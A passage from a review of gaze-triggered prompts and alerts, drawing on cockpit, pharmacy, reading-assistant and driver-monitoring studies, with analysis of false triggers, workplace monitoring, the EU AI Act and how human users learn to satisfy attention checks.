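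A spoken prompt can reach people wherever they are looking, which suits a cockpit with instruments spread over a wide area. But Lounis and colleagues note that pilots concentrating on visual information can fail to notice sounds, and suggest that a vibrating alarm might work better then. In a pharmacy, a spoken prompt would compete with telephone calls and coworkers' voices, and patients at the counter might overhear it. Text beside the Accept button seems a better default for pharmacists, because they will probably be looking at the button when they click it.

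The click is also a convenient moment for the prompt. An earlier prompt might reach a pharmacist who was about to look at the kidney values anyway, and a later one may come when the pharmacist is thinking about the next patient. Ratwani and Trafton (2011), in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, cite evidence that the most important property of a reminder is appearing just before the action it concerns, instead of from the start of the task.

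In tasks without a click, the interface needs another way to decide when to prompt the user. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained software to decide when to highlight events for someone supervising delivery drones, weighing the benefit of each highlight against the disruption it causes. They used simulated gaze for the training instead of real people. Initial results suggest that the software can do better than fixed rules, but people may respond to interruptions differently from the simulation.

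### Voice alerts based on expert scans

Lounis and colleagues later built FETA, the cockpit assistant they had planned, using recordings of 16 experienced airline pilots as its standard. Its alarm was a voice that called out prompts such as "check speed". Five professional pilots flew landings of varying difficulty with FETA in an Airbus A320 simulator.

According to *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025), a review whose lead author helped to develop FETA, the pilots looked more at their speed, vertical speed and heading, so the voice redirected their attention. Workload and deviations from the correct speed rose slightly in the easier landings, while heading accuracy and awareness of the situation tended to improve in the harder ones. Schwerd and Schulte report that the same evaluation found no improvement in performance.

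Five pilots are too few to settle whether FETA helps. One plausible reason for the poor result in easy landings is that the speed was usually fine, so obeying the voice diverted pilots' attention without benefit. A pharmacist would face the same problem if a voice asked for a kidney check on every unexamined record, even for drugs the kidneys do not clear. Causse and colleagues also mention that the voice could interfere with radio calls from air traffic control.

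A later assistant, HARVIS, prompts the pilot to look at a neglected flight parameter only if its value is also abnormal. Causse and colleagues report that seven professional pilots made more accurate and timely decisions about abandoning a landing with HARVIS than without it, although their mental workload did not fall significantly. But HARVIS also recommended when to abandon the landing, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the gaze prompts.

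### Voice alerts for unseen changes

Schwerd and Schulte tested voice alerts that sounded when the value a pilot had last seen was too out of date. Their ten participants, all men, ranged from private pilots to professionals, with 500 to 29,000 flying hours. Each trained for about an hour in a simulated fast jet, then flew for half an hour without alerts and half an hour with them.

The pilots had to follow a route at a given altitude and speed without an autopilot. Simulated gusts pushed the altitude or speed out of range about 3.5 times a minute. The simulator displayed poor visibility, so pilots could detect these changes only by reading the instruments. Five or six messages per session gave new targets, and two warnings per session required a practised response. In the alert session, a voice called out keywords such as "ALTITUDE" and "SPEED".

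Speed errors fell significantly (t(9) = 5.53, p = 0.0004). Altitude errors also fell (p about 0.08) and route errors rose (p about 0.11), but neither change was significant. The table shows how long pilots took to look at the relevant part of the display after something changed, with standard deviations in brackets.

| What changed | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 s (1.04) | 0.83 s (0.75) |
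| Speed | 1.25 s (1.56) | 1.09 s (1.19) |
| Route | 1.01 s (1.84) | 1.70 s (2.74) |
| Warning | 3.96 s (11.86) | 1.23 s (0.94) |
| Message | 7.93 s (22.49) | 3.18 s (3.45) |

For altitude and speed, the average times barely changed with alerts, but the times varied significantly less. One would expect this from a system that alerts pilots only when they are slow to look.

The averages for warnings and messages fell much more, mainly because very late detections disappeared. For warnings, a single late detection may account for nearly all of the change. Each session had 20 warnings, and the mean and standard deviation without alerts match what would result if pilots noticed 19 of them in about 1.3 seconds each and the other after nearly a minute.

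The voice alert is very unlikely to have caused the improvement for warnings, because it sounded only after a warning had gone unseen for five seconds, and probably none did. In the alert session, pilots noticed the 20 warnings after a mean of 1.23 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Given those figures, at most one warning could have gone unseen for five seconds, and only if the pilots noticed all the others after almost identical times. Pilots may have scanned more carefully because they had heard other alerts, or the very late detection in the first session may have happened by chance.

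The message alert had more opportunity to help. Times in the alert session varied too much for pilots to have noticed every message within five seconds, so the voice should have sounded for at least some messages.

Practice is another possible explanation for all the improvements, because the alert session always came second. An hour of training may not have been enough for pilots to reach their best performance in an unfamiliar simulator. But practice cannot easily explain why route errors rose. Schwerd and Schulte suggest that the speed and altitude alerts distracted pilots from the route, or that pilots began ignoring route alerts after hearing them when nothing was wrong. They also observed that the alerts increased stress in pilots already under a high workload.

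Schwerd and Schulte acknowledge that comparing the alerts to no support at all was somewhat unfair, since almost any support might have helped. A fairer comparison would be with a voice that called out every gust, about 105 times in half an hour. This would show whether staying silent when pilots are already paying attention improves performance or only makes the system less annoying.

### Trust in alerts that pilots could not explain

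After the alert session, the pilots filled in a short questionnaire. Most found the alerts helpful and appropriately frequent, and did not feel disturbed or distracted by them. Their ratings of trust and transparency were low.

The preprint of this study calls the ratings "mixed" in one place and "poor" in another. The journal version, *Triggering Cockpit Alerts Using an Eye-Tracking-Based Measure of Monitoring Performance* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2024, *Aviation Psychology and Applied Human Factors*), describes them as "generally positive" but reports that pilots criticised the lack of transparency. Both descriptions fit the questionnaire, depending on whether one gives more weight to usefulness or to trust.

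In interviews afterward, some pilots said they did not always understand why an alert had sounded, especially when their altitude, speed and route were within limits. They lost trust after a few such alerts. Some also thought a voice was suitable only for critical situations, not for small deviations.

The experimenters had told the pilots that an alerting system would be active, but not how it worked. The alert "ALTITUDE" meant that the altitude had changed since the pilot last looked. A pilot who didn't know this and heard the alert while flying at the correct altitude would reasonably have concluded that the system was faulty. Schwerd and Schulte recommend training pilots on the rule behind the alerts. They also suggest using visual alerts for less important information, or waiting until the pilot has finished the current task.

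Causse and colleagues credit the 2024 paper with showing that flight data substantially reduced unnecessary alerts. However, the experiment's only comparison was between alerts and no alerts, so it could not measure such a reduction. The published abstract also lists false positives among the main areas for improvement.

An interface can also display its reasons while people use it. Causse and colleagues describe another cockpit assistant, FOCUS, which displays a score for the pilot's situational awareness and a small copy of the main flight display that indicates which instruments to check to raise the score. Five pilots tried FOCUS in a simulator and gave positive feedback, but this does not show that they flew better.

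A written prompt could give its reason in one line, such as "This morning's kidney result has not been viewed since you opened this record." A pharmacist who had read the result on paper would see why the prompt had appeared and that it was unnecessary. One who had not read it would learn that there was a new result. Neither would learn much from the keyword "KIDNEYS".

### Reminders about a forgotten last step

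The clearest success for gaze-triggered cues comes from research on a simpler mistake called a *postcompletion error*, which is forgetting the last step of a task after achieving its main purpose. An example is taking the cash from a machine but leaving the bank card. Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2008), in *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements*, asked 38 students to fill in orders for ships on a computer. After a window confirmed that an order had been submitted, the student still had to click a "complete contract" button. In some trials, addition problems covered the screen for 15 seconds just before the last step. Students made the error 51.3% of the time after these interruptions, compared with 2.6% without them.

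Ratwani and colleagues used this experiment to derive a formula that estimates the probability of an error from whether the student has looked at the button and how many fixations the student has made since the previous step or the end of the interruption. Each further fixation multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.9, while a fixation on the button divides them by about 300. A red arrow pointing to the button was to appear when the estimated probability passed 75%. In the 2008 description, this happened after more than four fixations if the student had not looked at the button, and after 17 if the student had looked but not clicked.

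Ratwani and Trafton then tested the formula on new people. With 30 students doing the ship task, it flagged 15 of 18 errors and wrongly flagged 11 of 208 correct steps. With 36 students doing a share-trading task, it flagged 25 of 27 errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct steps. That is a good result for a formula developed on another task, and much better than the results of using gaze to predict correct decisions about factual claims.

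A final experiment tested the arrow as people worked. Thirty new students did the ship task, half with the arrow and half without. Each group had 180 chances to forget the last step.

| | No arrow | Arrow when gaze predicted an error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the last step | 17 (9.4%) | 3 (1.7%) |
| Error rate in trials with interruptions | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| Error rate in trials without interruptions | 1.1% | 0% |

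The overall difference was significant (p < 0.001). The arrow appeared at 13.9% of last steps, or about 25 times, and the group that saw it made 14 fewer errors. If the two groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the arrows prevented an error. The arrow appeared for only one of the three remaining errors. Unlike Schwerd and Schulte's pilots, these students knew in advance that the arrow would appear when the system detected a likely error, and that they could ignore it.

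The experiment had no group that saw the arrow every time they reached the last step, so it does not show that gaze-based cues reduce errors more than constant ones. Ratwani and Trafton argue that constant cues clutter the screen and annoy people, who learn to ignore them. These concerns are reasonable over months of use, but a 12-trial experiment might not reveal such problems. Li and colleagues offer some support from their air traffic control task, in which continuous warnings made people less aware of the warnings but better able to anticipate what would happen next.

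A simpler rule, showing the arrow after every interruption that came directly before the last step, might have worked nearly as well without an eye tracker. These interruptions occurred in two of every 12 trials (17%), so the arrow would have appeared about as often as the gaze-based one. The rule would also have covered most of the errors. Across four experiments, Ratwani and Trafton count only 11 errors that did not follow an interruption just before the last step, while the two experiments that tested the formula on new people produced 45 errors in total. A pharmacy could similarly show a reminder whenever a record had been open for 15 seconds without mouse or keyboard activity, which may mean that the pharmacist was on the telephone.

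Forgetting a last step is easier to correct than skipping verification. The students knew what to do and had every reason to do it, so an arrow that reminded them was enough. Clicking the button completed the task and required no interpretation. Ratwani and Trafton do not expect their formula to work for other kinds of procedural error, let alone for errors of judgement. The closest parallel is a pharmacist who meant to check the kidney values, took a phone call, and came back thinking the check was done. A prompt could plausibly help this pharmacist as much as the arrow helped the students.

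### Prompts to check an AI's answer

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an AI assistant that uses people's gaze to decide when to ask them to check its answer. Danry and colleagues built a reading assistant that used gaze to choose what to explain, and Klößner and colleagues trained software that has produced only simulated results.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a related design that responds to how much the user trusts the AI. It argues that people judge the next recommendation less well when their trust is very high or very low, and it proposes interventions that apply only when trust is above or below a set threshold. For example, when trust is so low that users may dismiss good advice, the assistant gives them extra information that supports its recommendation. This would help prevent users from rejecting a correct dose, an error that gaze-based prompts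 usually don't address.

A trust-based trigger could also prompt a pharmacist who looks at the kidney values but still accepts a harmful dose because they trust the system. But the paper's scenario assumes that the assistant can observe the user's trust after each interaction. A pharmacy might have to ask for a rating after every dose, which would itself interrupt the pharmacist. High trust would also be reasonable if the system were right 98 times in 100, so a threshold on trust alone could prompt pharmacists who justifiably trusted it and had checked the dose anyway.

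## False triggers, annoyance and workplace monitoring

A prompt can be unwelcome for two reasons. The pharmacist may already have checked the kidney values, perhaps on paper or with a glance that the tracker missed, in which case the prompt is a false trigger. Or the pharmacist may have skipped the check on a dose that was correct anyway. The hospital would still want a prompt in the second case, because nobody could be sure of the dose without checking, but the pharmacist loses a few seconds finding nothing wrong, much as after a false trigger.

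A more accurate detector produces fewer false triggers, but it does not reduce prompts on correct doses, which depend on how often the dosing system is wrong.

### How many prompts reach an error

Suppose, using invented figures, that pharmacists leave 20 of 100 recommendations unchecked, and that 5% of recommendations are wrong, whether or not anyone checks them. The detector catches 85% of the unchecked cases and misfires on 15% of the checked ones. The interface then issues 29 prompts, of which 17 are warranted and 12 are false. On average, only 0.85 of the 17 warranted prompts (5%) would concern a wrong recommendation. Even if every such prompt worked, pharmacists would see about 34 prompts for each one that stopped them from accepting a wrong dose unchecked.

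A perfect detector would improve this less than one might expect. It would issue 20 prompts, and 19 of them would concern correct doses.

The assumption that errors are independent of checking may be wrong, and the error rate among unchecked doses could be below or above 5%. Pharmacists may skip checks mainly on doses they have good reason to trust, which would make the rate lower. They may also skip checks on doses that merely look familiar, as in the example of the patient with failing kidneys, which would make it higher.

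The prompts would take little time. Per 1,000 recommendations, the interface would issue 290 prompts, and 8.5 of them would concern an unchecked wrong dose. If 80% of those led the pharmacist to look and half of the looks improved the decision, as in the earlier calculation, the prompts would prevent 3.4 errors. At five seconds each, 290 prompts take 24 minutes, or about seven minutes per error prevented. With a dosing system that was wrong only 2% of the time, preventing each error would take about 18 minutes. Many hospitals would accept either amount of time for a dangerous drug. It is harder to say how people would respond to 290 interruptions when so few of them reveal an error.

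In a day of 400 doses, this detector would interrupt the pharmacists 116 times. That is more than three times the 34 interruptions in the earlier example, which had fewer skipped checks and misfires.

A hospital can reduce the number of false triggers by prompting only about some recommendations. The table compares prompting about everything with two restrictions, using the same detector. The first restriction covers the 200 most uncertain recommendations, and assumes that the dosing system can mark these and that they include 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The second covers 50 doses of drugs that are lethal at the wrong dose, and assumes that the usual 5% of these recommendations are wrong.

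| Prompts per 1,000 recommendations | Total | User had checked | Unchecked, dose correct | Unchecked, dose wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 290 | 120 | 161.5 | 8.5 |
| The 200 most uncertain | 58 | 24 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| The 50 high-stakes doses | 14.5 | 6 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

Prompting only about uncertain recommendations removes 80% of the prompts but keeps 80% of the useful ones, so about one in nine of the remaining prompts concerns an unchecked wrong dose. This improvement depends entirely on how well the uncertainty scores predict wrong doses. If they did no better than chance, only 1.7 of the 58 remaining prompts would concern unchecked wrong doses, and pharmacists would have as much reason as before to find the prompts pointless.

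Restricting prompts to high-stakes doses leaves the ratio at one in 34, but each error matters more and the burden nearly disappears, since the pharmacists would get about six prompts a day. The share of false triggers stays at 41% under either restriction, and only a better criterion or tracker would lower it.

### An assistant that misread its users

Danry and colleagues offer the fullest account so far of how people react when a language model interprets their gaze. They recruited 41 adults and analysed data from 36, excluding three whose equipment disconnected and two who finished in under ten minutes. Each person read one passage about inflation and another about plate tectonics, then discussed each with a voice assistant. For one passage, the assistant had an analysis of the reader's gaze. For the other, it had a language model's prediction, based only on the text, of what a reader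 would find hard. The order varied between participants.

Both assistants looked for the reader's difficulties, which made the comparison demanding. The gaze-aware assistant's advantage in recall was real but small. With three recall questions per passage, the reported percentages correspond to 104 correct answers out of 108 with the gaze-aware assistant and 96 with the other, or one more correct answer for every four or five people. Readers also spoke less to the gaze-aware assistant, averaging 57 words against 83, perhaps because they had less need to explain what was troubling them. Their frustration was slightly lower with this assistant, but the difference was not significant.

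Participants then read a third passage and compared the two kinds of analysis side by side. Twenty-three of the 36 preferred the gaze-based one. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur roughly one time in eight. For the harder passages, participants no longer rated the gaze-based analysis as more accurate. Danry and colleagues suggest that both methods flag the same things when a text is difficult.

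In interviews, many readers said the gaze-aware assistant had found exactly what they were stuck on. But it mistook some readers' rereading for struggle, and one of them said the passages in question were "the parts I understood the best." Another reader skimmed a passage because the topic was familiar, and the assistant inferred that they needed more help. A third reader, who had not understood how the Earth's plates relate to the softer layer beneath them, doubted that eye tracking could ever detect that kind of problem.

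Danry and colleagues identify five participants who gave examples of the model misinterpreting rereading or comparison. The interviews were short and open-ended, so this count can't be used as an error rate. The researchers think they may have contributed to the problem by telling the model to look for likely needs. A verification interface could make similar mistakes if its developers told a model to look for signs of carelessness.

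They advise treating gaze as a hypothesis because the same eye movements can reflect confusion, checking, familiarity, tiredness or a deliberate way of reading. But they acknowledge that asking users to confirm an inference also takes attention and would become a burden in real time. In the early pilot sessions, interruptions frustrated people even when the assistant had correctly identified their difficulty.

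They therefore want users to control whether, when and how help appears. This suits a reading aid, because declining help has no other consequence for the reader. User control is harder to apply to verification, because the pharmacists most inclined to switch off the prompts may be those who trust the dosing system too much. A hospital could decide which doses need a prompt and let the pharmacist dismiss it with one click and a reason.

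### Annoying prompts and opaque rules

People dislike pop-ups even in short laboratory sessions. Bahr and Ford (2011), in *How and why pop-ups don't work*, ran two studies with 12 people each. While participants worked on three main tasks, nine pop-ups interrupted them and required a decision. Prompted with video of the session, participants described strong negative feelings about the pop-ups, especially annoyance.

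Participants still looked at the boxes, and their average time to the first glance stayed fairly stable, at 1.3 to 1.5 seconds. But Bahr and Ford inferred from the responses and total viewing time that people quickly learned to dismiss the boxes, both visually and mentally. A glance at a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the user has read it. A prompt about the dose a pharmacist is checking should be less irritating than a box that interrupts another task, although the pharmacist would see far more than nine prompts.

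Tolerance also varies between people. In a Firefox study by Mozilla (2019), two of eight participants were very annoyed by interruptions from the browser, three were not annoyed at all, and three were in between. The researcher assigned these ratings after interviewing the participants, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a prompt frequency that suits the average pharmacist could be intolerable to some colleagues.

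Designers have some choice in how a prompt attracts attention. Tasse, Ankolekar and Hailpern (2016) compared 15 ways of attracting attention on a web page with 1,505 people, measuring annoyance, likability, speed and recall. They recommend glowing shadows and message icons with badges. A soft glow around the kidney panel would be easy to build, but users might ignore it.

Prompts are worse when people can't work out what triggers them. In *Human Performance Risks and Benefits of Adaptive Systems on the Flight Deck* (2016), Dorneich, Rogers and colleagues analysed cockpit systems that change their own behaviour, then discussed eight storyboards of such systems with pilots. The pilots did not seem to distinguish these systems from ordinary automation when the triggering rules were simple and obvious. They saw more risk when the rules were so complex and opaque that the system's behaviour seemed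 unpredictable.

The pilots were judging storyboards, so their answers may not predict how they would react in flight. However, the ratings in Schwerd and Schulte's cockpit experiment fit the same pattern, since most pilots found the alerts helpful but trusted them little.

A learned model that combines fixations, pupil size and mouse movements might misfire less often than a simple rule, such as prompting a pharmacist who has not opened today's kidney result. But a pharmacist can understand the simple rule, predict when it will apply, and recognise at once when it has misfired. No experiment appears to have compared a simple gaze rule with a more accurate but opaque one, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a rule that people understand.

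Users have accepted some gaze-based designs, such as the music recommender by Millecamp and colleagues and the reading assistant. The recommender's explanations required no response, and the reading assistant displayed nothing until people had finished reading. Most participants in the convoy experiment reported not noticing the cues, which suggests little annoyance but is a drawback in a safety warning.

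None of these designs repeatedly asked people to recheck a decision they were ready to make. People's acceptance of these designs is evidence that they can tolerate an interface that responds to their eyes, but it doesn't show that pharmacists would tolerate 116 requests a day to look again.

### What a gaze record reveals

An eye tracker that helps a pharmacist make decisions can also let an employer monitor the pharmacist. A record of skipped checks would show who works quickly, who tires in the afternoon and who has begun to rely on the dosing system. Eye movements may reveal medical information too. AIN's *Honeywell and Harmon Eyes Tackle Pilot Sleepiness in the Flight Deck* reports that HarmonEyes, which sells eye-tracking software, had access to nearly 15 million records of eye movements, which its co-founder Adam Gross says contain signs of mental load, fatigue, Parkinson's disease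 and brain injury. This is a vendor's claim, and detecting a disease in one person at a work screen is harder than finding a pattern in millions of records. Still, a pharmacist who agreed to a dosing reminder would not expect a medical assessment, even an unreliable one.

Some developers try to avoid the problem of workplace monitoring by storing no data. The aerospace company Honeywell has built a system that checks pilots for sleepiness by analysing blinking, eye closure, yawning and head posture. AIN reports that the system neither records nor shares data from incidents. HarmonEyes says that its software produces an output every second and destroys the previous second's eye-tracking data.

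Deleting raw gaze data doesn't restrict who can see the results derived from it. HarmonEyes gives its outputs to the customer, who must get consent from the pilots or other users and can then, in Gross's words, "use it the way that they want." The company also suggests comparing expert and novice profiles to guide training and recruitment. An employer using a verification interface could likewise keep no gaze samples but store a daily list of the doses each pharmacist accepted without looking.

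Such a list would be unfair as well as intrusive. With the detector from the earlier example, it would show 29 misses for a pharmacist who skipped 20 of 100 checks. A colleague who made all 100 checks, but whose glasses made the tracker misfire 30% of the time, would have 30 misses.

The interface needs little data. While a record is open, the software has to store which relevant items the pharmacist has viewed, and it can delete that list once the pharmacist has decided. To find out whether the prompts work, a hospital could keep totals for the whole pharmacy, such as the number of prompts, how many led to a changed dose and how often pharmacists answered "Already checked".

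Deleting the gaze data makes it unavailable after a serious error, when investigators might want to know whether the pharmacist had seen the kidney values and a careful pharmacist might want the record as a defence. But the data would show only where the tracker estimated the pharmacist was looking, and an investigator could easily mistake that for proof of what the pharmacist knew.

Danry and colleagues recommend that developers explain what a system senses and infers, keep as little raw data as possible, and give users meaningful control over when sensing is active. They also warn that wearable cameras can record bystanders. In a pharmacy, smart glasses could film patients and their prescriptions, so a tracker fixed below the screen would be better.

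### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk AI systems must allow effective human oversight, with appropriate interface tools. Providers must enable the people who oversee these systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, particularly when it makes recommendations. A gaze-based prompt could be one way to meet this duty, but the article does not require eye tracking or proof that a person looked at the evidence.

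The same article does require verification in one area, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera feed. Two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This safeguard relies on a second person's check and does not involve monitoring the first person's eyes.

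Making users aware of automation bias may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on automation bias support that concern, because people kept accepting wrong advice after experimenters had warned them about it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These systems serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment. The obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, the last main date in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Dosing software that counts as a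 medical device may fall under the later date.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has separately prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the Commission reads the ban as covering employers who use such systems as well as the companies that sell them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban mainly to the imbalance of power in these settings. That imbalance is also a reason to doubt consent that employers collect from their own staff.

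Whether gaze logging falls under the ban depends on what the software infers. Recording that the pharmacist looked at the kidney panel before clicking does not appear to involve inferring an emotion. The Commission's non-binding guidance on the ban supports this reading. EPALE, the Commission's platform for adult education, summarises it as permitting eye tracking that detects unauthorised material in online exams, provided the system infers no emotions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists detecting physical states, such as fatigue in pilots, among the uses outside the ban.

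Whether the ban covers attention monitoring is less certain. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists an AI system that monitors students' or teachers' attention as an example of what the ban covers. EPALE describes the ban more narrowly, as covering the assessment of students' attention through emotion recognition. On the narrower reading, a fixed rule about which values a pharmacist has viewed would be lawful under this article, while a model that labelled the pharmacist bored or anxious would need the medical or safety exception. On the broader reading, even the fixed rule might need that exception. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action on any of the Act's prohibited practices, so enforcement had not clarified which reading applies.

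Software that the ban does not cover can still be high-risk. The employment entry in Annex III covers AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a hospital used AI to score pharmacists on missed looks and ranked them by those scores, the system would probably fall under this entry from December 2027. A hospital that used gaze data only to time a reminder and then deleted the data would have a better argument that it was not evaluating anyone. The EU's data protection law applies in either case, because gaze data linked to an identifiable pharmacist are personal data even if the software keeps them for only a few seconds.

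## Satisfying the trigger without checking

After using a three-second gaze gate for a month, any pharmacist will know what opens it. Premise 5 requires the interface's benefit to persist after users have learned this. Most experiments on gaze-triggered displays ended after one session, so they can't show whether it does.

*Gaming* means deliberately meeting the inspection criterion without verifying the recommendation. For example, the pharmacist looks at the kidney panel for three seconds while thinking about something else, then clicks Accept once the button becomes active. If the hospital ranked its staff by missed looks, gaming would also protect the pharmacist's ranking.

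Two other habits have much the same effect but involve no intent to cheat. After thousands of doses, the pharmacist may look at the panel and then the button out of routine, and believe they checked the number when they never took it in. The pharmacist may also start checking only when prompted, and take the absence of a prompt to mean that all is well.

Waiting for a prompt before checking can leave recommendations unverified, because the detector misses some skipped checks. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that pharmacists leave 20 of 100 recommendations unchecked and that the detector catches 85% of these cases. Even if every prompt leads to a proper check, three recommendations go through unverified. If the pharmacists then start checking only when prompted, the detector misses 15 of the 100, only slightly fewer than the 20 that went unverified before the hospital bought the eye trackers.

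A hospital could easily misread its own records of these habits. When pharmacists wait for the prompt, they look at the values unprompted less often, so triggers become more frequent. Gaming and automatic looking make triggers rarer, which a manager would probably mistake for better checking.

### How a criterion loses its value

When meeting the inspection criterion has no consequences, pharmacists meet it mainly because they want to know the kidney values, so a failure to look is a fairly good sign of a skipped check. Once the criterion controls the Accept button, even pharmacists with no interest in the values have a reason to look. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a stake in its value.

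In the earlier invented figures, 40 of 100 skipped checks and 45 of 900 proper ones lacked a look, so 47% of missing looks came from skipped checks. Suppose the people who skip verification learn to rest their eyes on the panel first, so that only 5 of their 100 cases lack a look. The trigger then catches 5 skipped checks instead of 40, and only 10% of missing looks (5 of 50) come from skipped checks. Since 10% of all recommendations go unverified, a missing look is no longer evidence of a skipped check. If the pharmacists who verify from memory pick up the same habit at the same rate, the share stays at 47%, but the trigger still catches only 5 skipped checks.

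The gate is meant to help people notice dangerous values, and they might do so in some of the 35 cases where they now look. But someone who can read the number in one second may come to treat all three seconds of looking as waiting time.

None of the experiments described so far measured how often people satisfy a gaze trigger without checking the recommendation. The permission-dialog study by Javed and Shehab came closest. It found that people with the gate could still identify most of the requested permissions after 20 repetitive dialogs, but it covered only one session and did not involve recommendations.

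### Gaze rules for partly automated cars

People have far more experience with attention reminders in partly automated cars. These cars control their own speed and steering on some roads, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the traffic. Some infer attention from the driver's hands, usually by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. Others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head, and only these are directly relevant to gaze triggers.

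UN Regulation 171 governs such systems in the European Union and several other countries. Its original text requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The car must at least track gaze, and may use head posture when it can't determine gaze or when head posture reveals a lapse sooner. A driver is visually disengaged when looking away from every area that currently matters for driving, and the dashboard doesn't count as one.

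The table gives the latest times at which the car must respond above 10 km/h if each warning comes as late as the regulation allows. Manufacturers may warn sooner or skip stages. The distances are for a car travelling at 120 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | Distance covered | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 167 m | A visual request to look back, usually with a second signal such as a sound |
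| 8 s | 267 m | A stronger request, always with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | 433 m | An instruction to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 s | 600 m | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

If a driver's inattention makes the car start such a stop more than once, the driver can't switch the system on again until the next trip.

A look back at the road can end the lapse if it lasts long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds. That is about the length of one fixation in the pharmacists' pill-matching study. If every look of this length counted, a driver could look elsewhere most of the time and still be classed as attentive. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to address repeated short looks away from the road. It suggests requiring a longer look back or issuing the next request immediately, but leaves the details to manufacturers.

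In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, Mütze (2024) of the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to the five-second limit shortly before the vote on the regulation. Mütze cited a 2006 study in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A separate EU rule on distraction warnings normally allows only 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. Mütze welcomed the move to monitoring gaze, because drivers can easily fool sensors that only detect hands, but added that determined drivers have fooled cameras too.

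Gaze has since become more important in these rules. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted further amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the new rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, with visual engagement as the primary safeguard. ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The same gap between looking and checking limits the pharmacist's gate. Regulators are still working on the criterion. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would keep the 200-millisecond minimum but add an assessment of changes in gaze direction.

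### What drivers learned in four weeks

The best-documented changes in behaviour come from cars that sensed drivers' hands on the steering wheel. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for four weeks. At the time, Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, monitored attention through the force on the steering wheel and did not use the cars' driver-facing cameras for this purpose.

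Each reminder began with a written message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
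| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Escalated reminders became 64% less common, while reminders that ended at the first stage became 26% more common. Both changes were statistically significant. Lockouts also fell, but this is weaker evidence because one driver accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts.

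These results could mean that the reminders improved attention. Drivers let far fewer reminders reach the later stages, and long lapses are probably the most dangerous. In the ten seconds before and after each first-stage reminder, glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between the first and last weeks, but glances at the car's central screen fell by 8, which implies that drivers watched the road almost as much as before.

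Drivers may instead have learned the timing of the reminders. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people developed an internal timer for such reminders after fairly brief exposure. In their own study, time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points around first-stage reminders, and time on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. When a reminder began, they took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both the first week and the last.

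The 80% in the table makes the learned-timing reading more convincing. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who were already touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to register. If the percentages apply to all first-stage reminders, those that caught a driver with both hands off rose from about 52 to about 189 per 1,000 miles. The overall increase of 26% therefore understates how much drivers' behavior changed. The early false triggers may have contributed by teaching drivers that the system required a nudge of the wheel. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the analysis, similarly says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people trained to think attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

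Drivers satisfied the sensor without using their hands in only 3% of reminders, so little of this was gaming in the strict sense. The pattern looks more like waiting for the prompt, since the drivers let go of the wheel, did something else, and returned to it when reminded. That is still a safer habit than ignoring the reminders until the car slows down.

Mueller and colleagues see signs that drivers learned to respond to the reminders and also learned when they could do other things. They can't separate the effect of the reminders from that of growing familiarity with the car, because no group drove without reminders. They also analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so total inattention could have risen or fallen. Four weeks may not have been long enough for habits to settle.

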